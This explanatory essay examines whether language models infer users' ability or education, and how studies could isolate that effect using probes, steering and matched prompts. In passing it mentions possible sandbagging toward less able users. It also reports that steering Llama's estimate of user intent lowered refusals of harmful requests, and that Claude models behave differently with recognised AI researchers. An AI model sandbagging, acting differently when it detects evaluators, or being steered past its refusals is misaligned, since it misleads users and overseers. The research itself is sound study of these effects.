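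They also warn against training Claude to follow rigid rules even when they don't serve the person, such as always recommending professional help when an emotional topic comes up. They worry that a model trained this way might learn to care more about protecting itself than about meeting people's needs. The same concern could apply to the smoking experiment above, in which models sent novices to a doctor more often than they sent experts. A model that gives this advice because someone seems inexperienced should still answer the question.

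OpenAI's current Model Spec addresses assumptions about users more directly. It includes a rule on inferred traits and a standard that personalisation should never leave users wondering whether there was a better answer. An earlier update, in August 2026, added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" (OpenAI, *Model Release Notes*, 2026). OpenAI has also argued that public clarity about how models behave matters for fairness as well as safety.

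Users can't easily check whether a model meets OpenAI's standard for personalisation, because they normally see only one answer. Someone who receives four plain sentences about ferritin doesn't know what the model would have written for a doctor. Askell and Carlsmith, like OpenAI, acknowledge that a model might not always behave as intended.

### A test for tailoring

The developers' rules and the experiments suggest three practical questions for judging an answer that a model has adapted to its user. Was the cue about the user relevant to the request? Did the answer lose anything the user needed? Could the user see what level the answer was written for and change it?

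A cue can justify one change to an answer but not another. If a student went to a Hindi-language school, that might be a reason to use simpler English, but it is not a reason to use simpler physics. Even for the English, asking the student would be better than guessing. Family income is a poor reason for either change, especially when the model knows that the student has passed a difficult entrance exam. A student's last attempt at a problem is much better evidence, because it shows which step went wrong. In the ferritin example, a misspelling is almost no evidence of how much the writer wants to know, whereas "I'm a doctor" is a good reason to use technical terms.

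Tailoring an answer to a relevant trait can still make it worse. Being a doctor is relevant to a question about quitting smoking, but in the smoking experiment, most models gave self-described experts fewer facts than they gave novices. Whether this was good tailoring depends on whether the experts needed the omitted facts. A checklist like the one suggested earlier for model judges would help evaluators decide, as long as they write it before seeing any answers and base it on what the person is trying to do. Testing readers' understanding, for instance with a few questions afterwards, would identify points that were in the answer but that readers missed.

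Giving users control over the level of an answer matters because models will sometimes guess wrong. In Panigrahi and August's study, seven of the 16 participants typed the level they wanted into the ordinary chatbot, and 13 appreciated the slider's flexibility. The slider also highlighted sentences that differed substantially from the previous version, which made changes easier to see. *Compounding Disadvantage* similarly recommends that educational systems offer explanations at several levels and let learners choose.

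These 16 people may have been unusually comfortable adjusting a chatbot, since most had backgrounds in science or computing and many used language models every day. Less experienced users might never touch the slider, or might not know that a fuller answer would help. A model could make the choice easier to notice by ending a short reply with an offer to explain the possible causes in more detail. The short reply should still include the essential information, because the hurried writer may close the chat before reading the offer.

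A simpler answer is worse if it leaves out something the user needs, even if the model simplified it in response to a relevant cue and the user had a slider to adjust it. If nothing important is missing but the model simplified the answer because of the user's income or spelling, the harm is harder to measure. The user might find the answer useful, or might feel patronised and stop asking questions.

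## Does a model form an internal estimate of the user's ability?

Misspellings might lead a model to simplify its answer either because they set a casual register or because they lower the model's internal estimate of the writer's ability. The answer alone isn't enough to tell which happened.

If a model only echoes the user's wording, the hurried writer could fix the problem with a spelling checker. If it estimates ability, the estimate could persist after the misspellings stop and affect answers to well-written questions later in the conversation. It could also affect more than vocabulary, such as whether the model mentions possible bleeding. But an estimate can combine several cues, so a stated medical degree might outweigh bad spelling. Sandbagging is also a more serious concern if models estimate which users are less able to notice a worse answer.

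An internal estimate here means information about the user's ability that a model infers from the text and uses to produce its reply. It need not be a conscious opinion. To show that a model has such an estimate, researchers need evidence that the information is present in the model and that the model uses it.

### Activations, probes and steering

A chat model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. It then passes these lists through a few dozen layers, each of which updates them using the lists for earlier tokens. The resulting numbers are called activations, and a model with about 8 billion parameters typically has 4,096 of them for each token at each layer. The activations at the end of a message carry information about the whole message, which the model uses to start its reply.

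The activations aren't labelled, so researchers train a probe to find out whether they carry information such as the user's education. A probe is a simple classifier that usually takes a weighted sum of the activations. Researchers train it on activations from many conversations with users whose education they know, then test it on new conversations. If the probe does well, that shows the information can be extracted from the activations, but not that the model uses it.

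Steering tests whether the model uses an internal estimate of the user's ability. Researchers choose a direction, which is a pattern of increases and decreases across the model's activations, and add it while the model processes a prompt. The prompt stays the same, so any change in the reply comes from the added pattern. A large change in any direction can disrupt a model, so careful researchers also test random directions of the same size.

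In *Scalably Extracting Latent Representations of Users*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025) say that a model represents its user only if what researchers read from the activations matches how the model goes on to behave, and changing it changes the behaviour. In their example, a user mentions the Eiffel Tower and later asks for the dollar exchange rate, and the model gives it in euros. They also found that reading a trait doesn't guarantee control over it. In Llama 3.1 8B, a program that read a single middle layer identified users' traits about as well as one that read every layer, but only the one that used every layer could reliably change the model's behaviour.

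### Probes for education

In 2024, Yida Chen and colleagues trained probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from the activations of Llama-2-Chat-13B. They built a dashboard that showed users these estimates and let them change the traits the model appeared to assign them. They trained the probes on synthetic conversations, generating between 2,900 and 4,500 for each trait by having GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat play users with particular traits.

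The researchers used two kinds of probe. Reading probes used activations recorded after a prompt that asked the model about the user. Control probes, which the researchers used to steer the model, used activations from the end of the user's own message. The reading probe for education was right 96% of the time, compared with 33% for always guessing the most common level.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, tested whether such a result requires a language model at all. In this October reanalysis, Garg trained an ordinary classifier on the same conversations, using only the frequency of words, word pairs and short sequences of letters. These are the shares of users that each method classified correctly:

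| Trait | Words only | Reading probe | Control probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 98% | 98% | 96% |
| Gender | 92% | 94% | 91% |
| Education | 97% | 96% | 93% |
| Socioeconomic status | 96% | 97% | 95% |

The word-only classifier and the reading probes scored within the margin of error of each other, and the control probes all scored slightly lower. For education, the classifier reached 98% from the user's messages alone, so the simulated users' wording revealed their education level. A model's activations must carry information about the wording for it to reply sensibly, so a probe could score 96% by picking up the same words.

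When Garg trained the classifier on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested it on those written by Llama-2-Chat, its accuracy fell to between 76% and 90%. This suggests that some of the clues it had learned came from how GPT-3.5 plays each type of person rather than from the users themselves. The test covered only the three traits other than education, because the released data included no education conversations written by Llama-2-Chat.

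Garg concludes that the probes' accuracy can neither establish nor rule out that the model represents these traits. If the model did estimate education, a probe could also read that estimate from its activations. But the words alone gave 97% accuracy, and the probe could hardly exceed that to show that the model had worked out anything more.

Another result in Garg's paper suggests a better test. Earlier researchers had trained probes on number comparisons to tell true statements from false ones, then tested them on Spanish–English translations. The probes scored 97%, while a word-only classifier trained and tested the same way scored 49%, about chance. To run a similar test for education, researchers could train a probe on users who state their degrees and test it on users who reveal their schooling in other ways, such as by mentioning a thesis defence. If the probe still worked, it would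 be detecting something more general than particular words.

Garg did not test steering, so the reanalysis does not affect the steering evidence. In *What Kind of User Are You?*, a 2025 follow-up to the dashboard work, Chen, Wu and colleagues report directions for the same four traits in several open-weight chatbots. Steering along these directions changed the style and content of replies. The researchers also used causal mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect passes through a particular internal step. The results suggested that the directions help determine the replies.

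These results support the claim that patterns associated with a user's apparent education can influence what a model writes. They are weaker evidence that the patterns represent education. A direction learned from simulated conversations might partly represent plain wording, in which case adding it would make replies plainer even if the model had formed no estimate of the user. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that confounds complicate the analysis.

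### A direction for expertise

Fuentes and Mueller, in their August 2026 paper, looked for expertise more directly. They wrote a set of expert statements, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years", and a set of novice statements, such as "I'm just starting to learn about this topic". None of the statements mentioned a profession. They averaged a model's activations over each set, at a middle layer, and subtracted one average from the other:

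e = mean activations for expert statements − mean activations for novice statements

The result, e, is the expertise direction. A user's expertise score measures how far the activations at the end of the prompt point in that direction:

score = (h · e) ÷ ‖e‖

Here h is the list of activations, h · e means multiplying the matching numbers in h and e and adding the results, and ‖e‖ is the length of e. Suppose a model had two activations instead of thousands. If the expert statements averaged (5, 2) and the novice statements averaged (1, −1), e would be (4, 3), with a length of 5. A prompt with activations (3, 1) would score (3 × 4 + 1 × 3) ÷ 5 = 3, and one with activations (1, 1) would score 1.4, closer to the novice end.

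The researchers tested Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B on 2,000 questions that people in 20 professions might ask at work. They steered each model by adding multiples of e to its activations or subtracting them. In Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B, adding e raised the reading level of the answers and subtracting e lowered it, by amounts that varied with the profession. If steering only disrupted the models in a general way, adding and subtracting e would be unlikely to have opposite effects.

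In one example, a developer asked what to include in their first pull request (a proposed change to shared code). Without steering, Llama recommended a small, well-documented contribution. When steered towards the novice end, it began by explaining what a pull request is, so steering can change what an answer covers as well as how difficult its wording is. Steering towards the expert end had a less obvious effect, since that answer recommended a description that even non-technical colleagues could follow.

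The answers stopped at 100 tokens, roughly 75 words, so these reading levels describe only their openings.

Stating a profession relevant to the question also produced a higher expertise score than stating an unrelated one in nearly all of the 20 fields. Fuentes and Mueller added the statement of the user's profession after each question.

Wording alone explains this result less easily than it explains those of the education probes. The statements used to build the direction contained no job titles, so a classifier trained only on their words would have no basis for rating a nurse above a carpenter on a medical question. The model had to relate the job to the question. Still, the score might reflect how well the job fits the question rather than how much the person knows. Akpinar and colleagues found that this kind of fit could affect accuracy much more than the user's apparent level did.

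### Education, income and other traits

In both of the larger models, the expertise score was also higher for college graduates than for people who had never attended college, but this was not true in Gemma-2-2B. The user's stated education also changed the reading level of the answers.

That difference in reading level was larger in the chat models than in the base versions, which had not been trained to follow instructions, but the ranking of groups by expertise score was largely the same. Fuentes and Mueller suggest that models learn to adapt their replies to the user's expertise during this training. If so, models may already distinguish between users after learning from general text, and the instruction training may make their replies depend more on that distinction.

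Gender, race and income affected the expertise score more often than they affected the reading level of the answers, though they should have no bearing on a user's expertise once the model knows their profession and education. The scores didn't always follow stereotypes. Gemma-2-9B, for example, gave high scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. Adding a relevant profession generally reduced the differences, though it often increased them in Gemma-2-9B.

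Fuentes and Mueller conclude that tests of a model's answers can miss biases in its activations. But their evidence on gender and race is mixed. They describe differences between these groups in the main text but report no significant ones in the caption to the overall comparison. They do find significant differences within particular professions.

Only socioeconomic status changed the answers as well as the score. The chat models wrote at a higher reading level for high-income users in most professions, much as the models in *Compounding Disadvantage* did for high-income students. But the expertise score doesn't seem to explain this in Gemma-2-9B, because low-income users had high scores there and should have received more complex answers if the score were responsible. The model may have responded to income in some other way.

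One experiment tested whether steering along the expertise direction could change hiring decisions. The models read 111 CVs for an IT job and answered yes or no on whether the company should hire each applicant. Steering away from expertise lowered the hiring rate by about 25 percentage points in both Gemma models and 54 in Llama. Steering towards it raised the rate by 25 points in Gemma-2-2B but by less than 4 in the other two, which were already accepting most applicants.

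These results show that the direction can influence more than vocabulary, but they make the direction harder to interpret. The applicant was not the user, so the direction may represent the expertise of whoever the text describes. It also closely resembled directions the researchers built for several other work-related traits, such as adaptability and motivation. In Llama, rejected applicants often had higher expertise scores than accepted ones. The direction may therefore capture something broader than expertise.

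### Less scripted conversations

Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, tested whether probes trained on explicit cues also work on less scripted text. An explicit cue might be a user saying they have studied a topic for years, which few people tell a chatbot. On Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and OLMo 3 7B, the probes had F1 scores of 0.98 or 0.99 on new prompts with explicit cues, but only 0.39 to 0.43 on the less scripted text. F1 penalises both missed and false identifications and has a maximum of 1.

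Part of this drop may come from the format, since every explicit prompt began with a greeting and a cue. The probe was also scored differently on the less scripted text, where it had to predict the model's own guess about the user because nobody had recorded the user's real traits. More than half of this text was adversarial prompts, so it wasn't typical of chatbot use. Even so, the result is a reason not to assume that a probe trained on scripted users can detect what a model infers about real ones.

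For their own method, Holmov and colleagues showed the model a conversation and had it guess 13 traits of the user through multiple-choice questions, including education (school or university) and the complexity of the user's reasoning. They then trained a simple program to compress the activations from the conversation into 128 numbers and insert them into a second copy of the model that had not seen the conversation, so that the copy would give the same answers as the original from those numbers alone.

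Editing the 128 numbers changed the model's guess about the user. In Llama, edits aimed at a particular trait changed the model's answer about that trait 78% of the time, compared with 13% for random changes of the same size. The targeted edits also changed answers about other traits 37% of the time, so trying to change only a user's apparent education might also change their apparent income or intentions.

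The strongest evidence that such estimates affect models' behavior comes from a test of refusals. Researchers changed Llama's internal estimate of the user's intent from adversarial to benign but kept the harmful requests the same, and refusals fell from 98% to 62%. Random changes had a much weaker effect, as did changing the estimate of the user's gender.

A model can therefore answer or refuse the same request depending on what it has inferred about the user. This makes it more plausible that Claude 3 Opus's refusals to less educated foreign users involved an inference about them, but it doesn't establish that, because Llama is a different model and intent is more relevant to a harmful request than education is to a science question. Holmov and colleagues did not report whether changing a user's apparent education made the answers less accurate.

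Some other methods show only that a model can infer a trait when the task requires it. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looked for the individual units that lead a model to name a user's gender, country, occupation or religion. The users shared a fact about themselves and asked for a Wikipedia-style biography box, and the researchers started the reply so that the model had to fill in the trait. The model might not infer the trait when someone just asks about a ferritin result.

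### Larger and current models

Most of these experiments used models with 2 to 13 billion parameters. Larger models might estimate ability more accurately, or they might have learned to keep such estimates from affecting their answers. Choi and colleagues extended their method for reading users' traits to Llama 3.1 70B, but they evaluated it on traits such as gender, country and occupation, not on education.

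Asking the model what it has inferred may not work. On real conversations, the 70-billion-parameter model named the user's gender correctly 26% of the time when asked an open question and 6% when given options. Choi and colleagues' program identified it correctly from the model's activations 47% of the time. That is still poor, but it suggests that a model's activations can contain information about a user that doesn't appear in its answers.

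Experiments with current commercial models mostly have to rely on behaviour. In *User awareness in frontier models*, Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues (2026) told Claude models who the user was and compared their responses to prominent AI researchers with their responses to ordinary members of the public. With the prominent researchers, Claude Sonnet 5 rated its chance of solving hard problems 1.5 percentage points lower on average. It also reasoned before answering in a larger share of borderline requests, by 10 percentage points.

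The largest effects involved particular people, such as Amanda Askell, who leads the training of Claude's character at Anthropic. When Zhong and colleagues repeated part of the experiment on 24 models from six families, 22 expressed less confidence in their own behaviour with Askell than with ordinary users. The difference was statistically significant in 16 of them. Current models can evidently use information about who is asking, but a famous name conveys a person's job, opinions and reputation as well as their expertise.

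In the main experiment, the models' written reasoning mentioned recognising the user in only 0.84% of trials, although only summaries of the reasoning were available. Stating that the user worked in AI alignment also changed the models' behaviour, but the models then mentioned the user more often. Turning reasoning off also weakened those changes much more than it weakened the effect of a recognised name. A stated job and a recognised name may therefore influence a model in different ways.

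Researchers would need to read and change a current model's activations to find out whether it acts on an estimate of the user's ability. They could ask it factual questions that contain no cue about the user, steer its activations along a direction that represents low user education, and see whether its accuracy falls. Steering along random directions and directions for unrelated traits would serve as controls. A harder but more informative experiment would start with prompts that mention the user leaving school at fifteen and already produce worse answers. If removing the education direction restored the model's accuracy, this would be good evidence that the drop depended on an internal representation of the user's education. If accuracy stayed low, the model might be responding to the wording or using a representation that the researchers had missed.

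Anyone with suitable hardware can run such experiments on an open-weight model. Choi and colleagues trained their program on one H100, a high-end AI chip, for the 8-billion-parameter Llama and on eight H100s for the 70-billion-parameter version. On a closed model such as Claude Sonnet 5, only the developer, or outside researchers it gives access to the activations, could run them.

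## Why is it hard to show that a model is rewarding ability or effort?

If the careful writer gets a better answer about ferritin than the hurried writer, and the gap is too consistent to be chance, there could be several explanations. The careful writer may have included facts that the hurried writer left out, or asked a slightly different question that models answer well. Their spelling and sentence structure may have made the request easier to interpret, or led the model to reply in a more thorough style. Or the model may have inferred that the careful writer was able or diligent, and given a better answer for that reason.

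A model treats people differently only if its answers depend on what it infers about them. Differences in the information users give, the questions they choose and their wording could each produce the same gap in answers, even if the model made no estimate of its users. The remedy also depends on the cause. Asking for missing facts would close a gap caused by missing information, but it wouldn't help someone who got a worse answer because the model had inferred they couldn't follow a full one.

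### A worked example

In an invented study, a model answers the same medical questions for four kinds of user. The wording suggests either a novice or an expert, and the request is either sparse or complete, meaning that it includes the relevant symptoms and earlier results. These are the average scores out of 100:

| | Sparse request | Complete request |
|---|---|---|
| **Novice wording** | 60 | 78 |
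| **Expert wording** | 62 | 80 |

A study that compared only sparse requests from novices with complete requests from experts would report a gap of 20 points. The full table shows that 18 of those points come from the extra information and 2 from the user cue:

80 − 60 = (78 − 60) + (80 − 78) = 18 + 2

In real use, experts and novices both send a mix of complete and incomplete requests. If 80% of experts' requests and 30% of novices' requests are complete, experts average 76.4 and novices 65.4. The gap is now 11 points, and the cue still accounts for 2 of them. The gap would shrink further if novices learned to include their symptoms, even though the model hadn't changed. This is one reason correlations in usage data, such as Anthropic's, are weak evidence of how a model treats individuals.

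The division isn't always this neat. If the expert's complete request scored 86 instead of 80, the cue would add 2 points for a sparse request and 8 for a complete one. No single figure would describe its effect, so a study should report both.

Even the 2 points may not reflect perceived ability, because expert wording changes the text of the request as well as any impression of the writer. In a short request, it can also imply facts that the request leaves out. For example, a doctor who asks about low ferritin has probably already considered the obvious causes.

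### Missing information

Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026), in *Wrong with Confidence*, measured how much accuracy falls when a question is missing information but nothing about the user changes. They gave five open-weight models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b, two versions of each of 142 factual questions. The shorter version left out what the question was about, so a question about Geronimo's tribe became "Of which tribe was this chief?" The share of correct answers fell from 59.9% to 31.8%.

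Wrong answers were no more common for the shortened questions (34.5% of replies) than for the full ones (38.5%), because the models asked for clarification or declined in about a third of the shortened cases. A study that counts only correct answers would score a sensible request for the missing name as a failure, so clarification needs its own category.

Few people leave out the whole subject of their question. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) looked at more typical omissions. They collected 176 cases in which junior researchers had reworded a request to a research agent, a system that searches for sources and writes a long report, and had added something they first left out. The missing detail was the scope of the question, such as a period or a place, in 45% of the cases and a technical term in 37%. Wen and colleagues then removed such details from the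 questions in three existing tests, for example by replacing "NSAIDs", the name of a class of drugs, with "pain relievers".

The three agents tested, including GPT-5.4 with search tools, generally wrote reports that met the original need less well when the request lacked scope or terminology. The citations supported the reports' claims about as well as before, so a reader would have had little reason to suspect a problem. The agents usually gave no sign of noticing that anything was missing. An expert who knows the right term could therefore get a better report even if the agent inferred nothing about expertise.

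People often can't fix this by trying harder, because they rarely know what the model lacks. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes an ambiguous request, which has more than one reading, from an underspecified one, which is clear but lacks facts needed to solve the problem. For example, someone who asks about a low ferritin result may not know that heavy periods or a family history of bowel disease would matter.

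In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 adults in the UK invented medical scenarios and assigned most participants to get help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, all old models now. When the models received the full scenarios directly, they named a relevant condition 94.9% of the time. In conversations with participants, they did so in 66% to 73% of cases. In 16 of the 30 conversations that the researchers read closely, the participant's opening message gave only part of the necessary information.

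Participants' final answers included a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, so a further loss came after the models replied. This matters for any study that measures whether users succeeded rather than how good the models' answers were, because two people can receive equally good answers and differ in whether they recognise the useful part.

Crossing the user cue with the content, as in the worked example, removes this confound. Each apparent user sends the same sparse request and the same complete request, word for word. The cue must not add facts of its own, which is easy to get wrong. In another part of their study, Sadi and colleagues introduced some users with the sentence "I'm a patient who was just prescribed this." Answers to these users contained a safety warning 99.2% of the time, compared with 90.8% for anonymous users. The researchers did not attribute this difference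 to being a patient, because the sentence also mentions a medicine, which is itself a reason for caution.

### Users who are easier to serve

In a conversation, people also differ in how they respond to the model's questions and suggestions. *A Three-Tier Persona Vector for Controllable User Simulation in Agentic Evaluation* (Khedar, Eshita and colleagues, PayPal, September 2026) used a language model to play customers who differed in traits such as patience, digital literacy and subject knowledge. Across 49,331 conversations, customer-service agents achieved the customer's goal 51.2% of the time for the least successful type of user, who was highly sensitive to cost, and 67.0% of the time for the most successful type. The most successful types knew what they wanted, gave complete details and accepted the agent's suggestions.

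Only the simulated customer was given the traits in its instructions, so the agent could learn about them only from the conversation. The simplest explanation for the 15.8-point difference is that cooperative, well-informed customers are easier to serve. A shop assistant who treated everyone identically would probably complete more sales with customers who could say what they wanted.

The study also varied how customers opened the conversation, independently of their traits. A simple opening might be "Dispute this charge", while a vague one might say only that something was wrong with the account. These are the percentages of conversations in which the agent achieved the goal:

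| Opening | Tech-savvy customer | Budget-conscious customer | Error-prone customer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 72.1 | 58.4 | 61.2 |
| Medium | 68.3 | 53.7 | 56.8 |
| Complex | 61.5 | 47.2 | 48.9 |
| Vague | 54.8 | 39.1 | 36.5 |

Replacing a simple opening with a vague one lowered performance by 17 to 25 points, more than the difference between any two of these customers with the same simple opening. Complex openings also did worse than simple ones, despite being longer and more detailed. Naming the task clearly seems to have helped more than describing it at length, although a complex opening may also have led to a harder conversation.

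Khedar and colleagues describe the effects of customer type and opening as additive, but their figures fit this only roughly. The gap between tech-savvy and error-prone customers grows from 11 points with simple openings to 18 with vague ones. They also have not had people check whether the simulated customers are realistic. This is a serious weakness because when Bean and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated users, the simulated users did better than the real ones and predicted their results poorly.

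An experimenter can keep a user's cooperation from affecting the result by scoring a single reply to a fixed request. For longer conversations, the experimenter can fix the user's later messages in advance, although these may not suit some of the model's replies.

### Different questions

People from different backgrounds also want different things from a chatbot. In *The AI Gap*, Bassignana, Cercas Curry and Hovy (2025) surveyed 1,000 people in the UK and US and collected 6,482 of their real prompts. Participants placed themselves on a ten-step social ladder, which the researchers divided into lower, middle and upper class. Middle- and upper-class participants used chatbots more for writing, coding and data analysis, while lower-class participants used them more for brainstorming, general knowledge and conversation.

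Participants from different classes made different requests even on the same broad subject. For example, a lower-class participant asked about the best way to reduce their debt, while an upper-class participant asked how long to invest for. A model could be better at answering one of these questions than the other, and its average score would then differ by class even if it answered the same question equally well for everyone.

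Lower-class participants also wrote longer prompts, averaging 27.0 words compared with 18.4 for upper-class participants, so prompt length is a poor proxy for privilege or ability. Bassignana and colleagues did not measure answer quality, and social class is not the same as ability, so their survey shows how a confound could arise but not its size.

In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics* (June 2026), Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues measured how a conversation's topic affects models' advice. They took more than 34,000 real conversations whose human participants had described their own age, education, ethnicity and other traits. They added an unrelated question to the end of each conversation, such as what salary to ask for or whether to see a doctor, and had Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen3.6 27B answer it.

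Differences between social groups were small. Each subject other than salary had 50 yes-or-no questions, and even the two most different groups got different answers to at most 2.5 of them. Significant differences in recommended salary between groups never exceeded $571, although individual conversations could shift the recommendation by up to $20,000. Education was among the traits that mattered least.

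The topic of the earlier conversation was generally the strongest predictor of the advice. People who had been discussing luxury travel got higher salary recommendations, and people who had been discussing a job search got lower ones. The researchers also compared pairs of users directly. These are the average differences between the salaries that Gemma recommended to two users:

| | Same topic | Different topics |
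|---|---|---|
| **Same social group** | $1,494 | $1,678 |
| **Different social groups** | $1,508 | $1,681 |

Two people from the same social group who had discussed the same topic got salary recommendations almost $1,500 apart. A change of topic added $173 to $184 to that difference, and a change of social group added $3 to $14, so most of the variation in this comparison came from something else. The topic categories here were broad. The study's other collection had finer categories, and there a statistical model that relied most heavily on topic accounted for 78% of the variation in Llama's salary advice.

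Groups can also get different answers because they discuss different topics. Younger people talked about job searches more often and got slightly lower salary recommendations. When Neplenbroek and colleagues controlled for topic, the estimated influence of social traits fell by about 14%, so topic explained only a small part of it. Someone told to ask for less money because they mentioned job hunting may still lose out, even if the model never estimated their ability.

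These results are about advice, and a higher recommended salary isn't a more accurate one. The researchers also turned off the models' extended reasoning to save computation. The results still show why comparisons of quality need to hold the question constant. Matched prompts do this by giving every apparent user the same question. A study of real conversations should compare people who asked about the same thing, using categories narrow enough to separate questions about debt from questions about investment.

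### What else a biography changes

Even when the question and facts stay the same, a biography can change the answer for reasons unrelated to the user's ability. The most obvious reason is caricature, which may lead the model to impersonate the user, as Claude seemed to do with some of Poole-Dayan and colleagues' biographies. Experimenters can reduce this risk by writing every biography in plain standard English and telling the model that it describes the user, not a role to play. They should also count replies in the user's voice separately.

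A second difficulty is that changing one stated trait can change others that the text never mentions. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, found that when models stand in for human subjects in experiments, varying the factor under study also shifted unstated factors that should have stayed constant. In *Persona Following Is Not Selective Control* (2026), for example, changing only a simulated person's attitude to risk can change which colour of phone case the model picks for them. A chatbot answering a user isn't simulating that user, but it could fill gaps in a similar way. From "I left school at fifteen", it might also infer an age, an income or a country.

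Stating the other traits would hold them constant, but Gui and Toubia warn that this makes them artificially prominent. A user who gives their age, income and hobbies before asking about iron is no longer typical. Weeber and colleagues offer a workable compromise for names and past conversations. They varied one trait, kept the other two fixed, and repeated the comparison with five combinations of the fixed traits. Yousefi and colleagues, whose smokers differed in several ways at once, do not attribute the differences in the answers to expertise and call for a follow-up that varies one attribute at a time.

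A model may also react to extra text of any kind. Vaugrante and colleagues found that repeating the task significantly improved the accuracy of both Llama 3 models they tested, though the repetition added no information about the task or the user. In *FinPersona-Bench* (2026), a test of simulated financial agents, a neutral notice that the simulation was for research slightly but detectably changed how closely Claude Sonnet 4.6 kept to its assigned behaviour. That result is based on five runs per condition.

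The remedy is a placebo, meaning irrelevant text of the same length in the same position. Sadi and colleagues' results suggest that one placebo isn't enough. On 50 medical questions, their models wrote an average of 188 words for an anonymous user, 259 for a patient, and 268 for a physician or a researcher. The difference between patients and physicians was not significant. Most of the increase came from stating any identity, but comparing only the physician with the anonymous user would have made it look like a large effect of expertise. The fairest baseline for an expert biography is therefore a biography that doesn't mention expertise. Sadi and colleagues measured length, so the longer answers may not have been better.

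### Wording or an estimate of the writer

It is hard to separate the effect of wording from the effect of what a model infers about the writer, because a change in style can affect both. Tonneau and colleagues partly separated them for race by asking models to guess users' race from the same prompts used to measure their advice. OLMo2-7B never guessed that a user was Black from questions in African American English, yet the dialect changed its advice by 4% to 8%, more than for either of the other models. The wording seems to have changed the answers without any inference about race.

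In other cases the guess did matter. When a statistical analysis included both the model's guess and the race that the prompt was meant to signal, the guess was usually the better predictor of the answer. Asking for the model's guess is therefore a useful, though imperfect, check on the cue. Neplenbroek and colleagues asked Kimi K2.6, a much larger model, to guess people's education from real conversations. It did no better than random guessing and much worse than always naming the most common level. If a cue is that weak, finding no quality gap doesn't show how the model would treat someone it did recognise as less educated.

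Another approach is to vary both the spelling and whether the user states a credential. Suppose misspellings lower the score by 6 points when the user says nothing about themselves. If this happens because misspellings lower the model's estimate of the user's ability, the loss should shrink when the user says they are a haematologist. If it stays at 6 points, the spelling itself is the more likely cause.

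Model judges can create the same confusion during scoring. A judge that sees the request alongside the answer may give the answer credit for a polished request, or grade it more leniently if the request is clumsy. Scoring every answer against one clean version of the request solves this, as Zhou and colleagues did with their reference translations. Wen and colleagues similarly scored answers to incomplete requests against the complete ones.

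### What the product adds

People mostly use models through products, which can give some users better answers for reasons unrelated to their prompts. A paid plan may offer a stronger model or more use of it, and Bassignana and colleagues note that better-off people can more easily afford one. If the haematologist pays and the hurried writer doesn't, any difference between their answers may only reflect a difference between the models they used.

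Some products also choose a model or an amount of reasoning for each request. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began sending requests to either a faster model or a slower reasoning model, partly based on how complex each request seemed. A long, carefully written message could therefore get more computation, and a better answer, than a short, hurried one. In that limited sense the product would reward the user's effort. But it would be responding to the apparent difficulty of the request, and a long message pasted from a website could have the same effect.

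Stored memory can also make the answers to identical questions differ. Poole-Dayan and colleagues warned in 2024 that ChatGPT's memory feature could lead to unequal treatment of people who are already marginalised. But if a model answers one user better because it has saved a relevant fact, such as last year's ferritin result, an outsider could mistake this for a reward for loyalty or experience.

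Experiments through a developer interface avoid most of these problems because the researcher chooses the model and writes everything it receives, apart from any text the provider adds. But Tonneau and colleagues point out that the results may not match what users see, because the product can add its own instructions, filters and processing. A complete investigation needs to test both the developer interface and the product. In the product, researchers would use new accounts with memory off, repeat the test on free and paid plans, and record which model answered and how long it reasoned wherever the product shows this.

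### A study that could isolate perceived ability

The study would use questions with answers that don't depend on the user's education, and prepare a sparse and a complete version of each. Before the request, the model would see one of five texts:

| Text before the request | What it controls for or tests |
|---|---|
| None | The model's ordinary performance |
| A neutral passage that describes nobody | The effect of extra text |
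| A user biography with no mention of education | The effect of knowing anything about the user |
| The same biography, with little education | Low apparent ability |
| The same biography, with a degree relevant to the question | High apparent ability |

The texts would be equally long and written in the same plain English. Each biography would have at least ten versions, with different ages, places and hobbies, and each version would appear with both levels of education. The instructions would present the biography as a description of the user and let the model reason before answering.

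The main comparison would be between high and low education on complete requests. On sparse requests, a model might reasonably use the biography to guess the missing facts, which would make a difference harder to interpret. Detecting a gap of two percentage points in accuracy would take about 1,400 questions with one answer per prompt, if answers to the two versions differed in correctness on 7% of questions. Using ten prompts per question and five answers per prompt would bring the total to 70,000 answers per model.

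Before collecting any answers, the researchers would register their main comparison and list what each correct answer must contain. They would remove any phrase in the answers that revealed the user's background, then show judges the answers and the complete request without the biography. They would count wrong answers, omissions, refusals and requests for clarification separately. In a separate copy of each conversation, they would ask the model to estimate the user's education, to check that it had detected the cue.

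The researchers would then repeat the comparison with other cues, such as varying spelling and a stated credential independently, or including earlier messages that reveal the user's knowledge. A gap that appeared with only one kind of cue would more likely reflect that cue's wording. With open-weight models, they could also steer the model along its internal direction for education and see whether the gap changed.

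Testing effort requires a different pair of sentences. One user could write "I spent the weekend collecting these results" and another "My clinic's app collected these results", each followed by the same results. The two messages would contain the same medical information and be about equally long, but only the first would describe work the user did.

Comparing both education levels with the biography that leaves education out would show the direction of any effect. If the degree raised the score above that baseline, the model would be giving better answers to people who seem able. If the degree made no difference and little schooling lowered the score, the model would be giving worse answers to people who seem less educated, and "rewarding ability" would be the wrong description.
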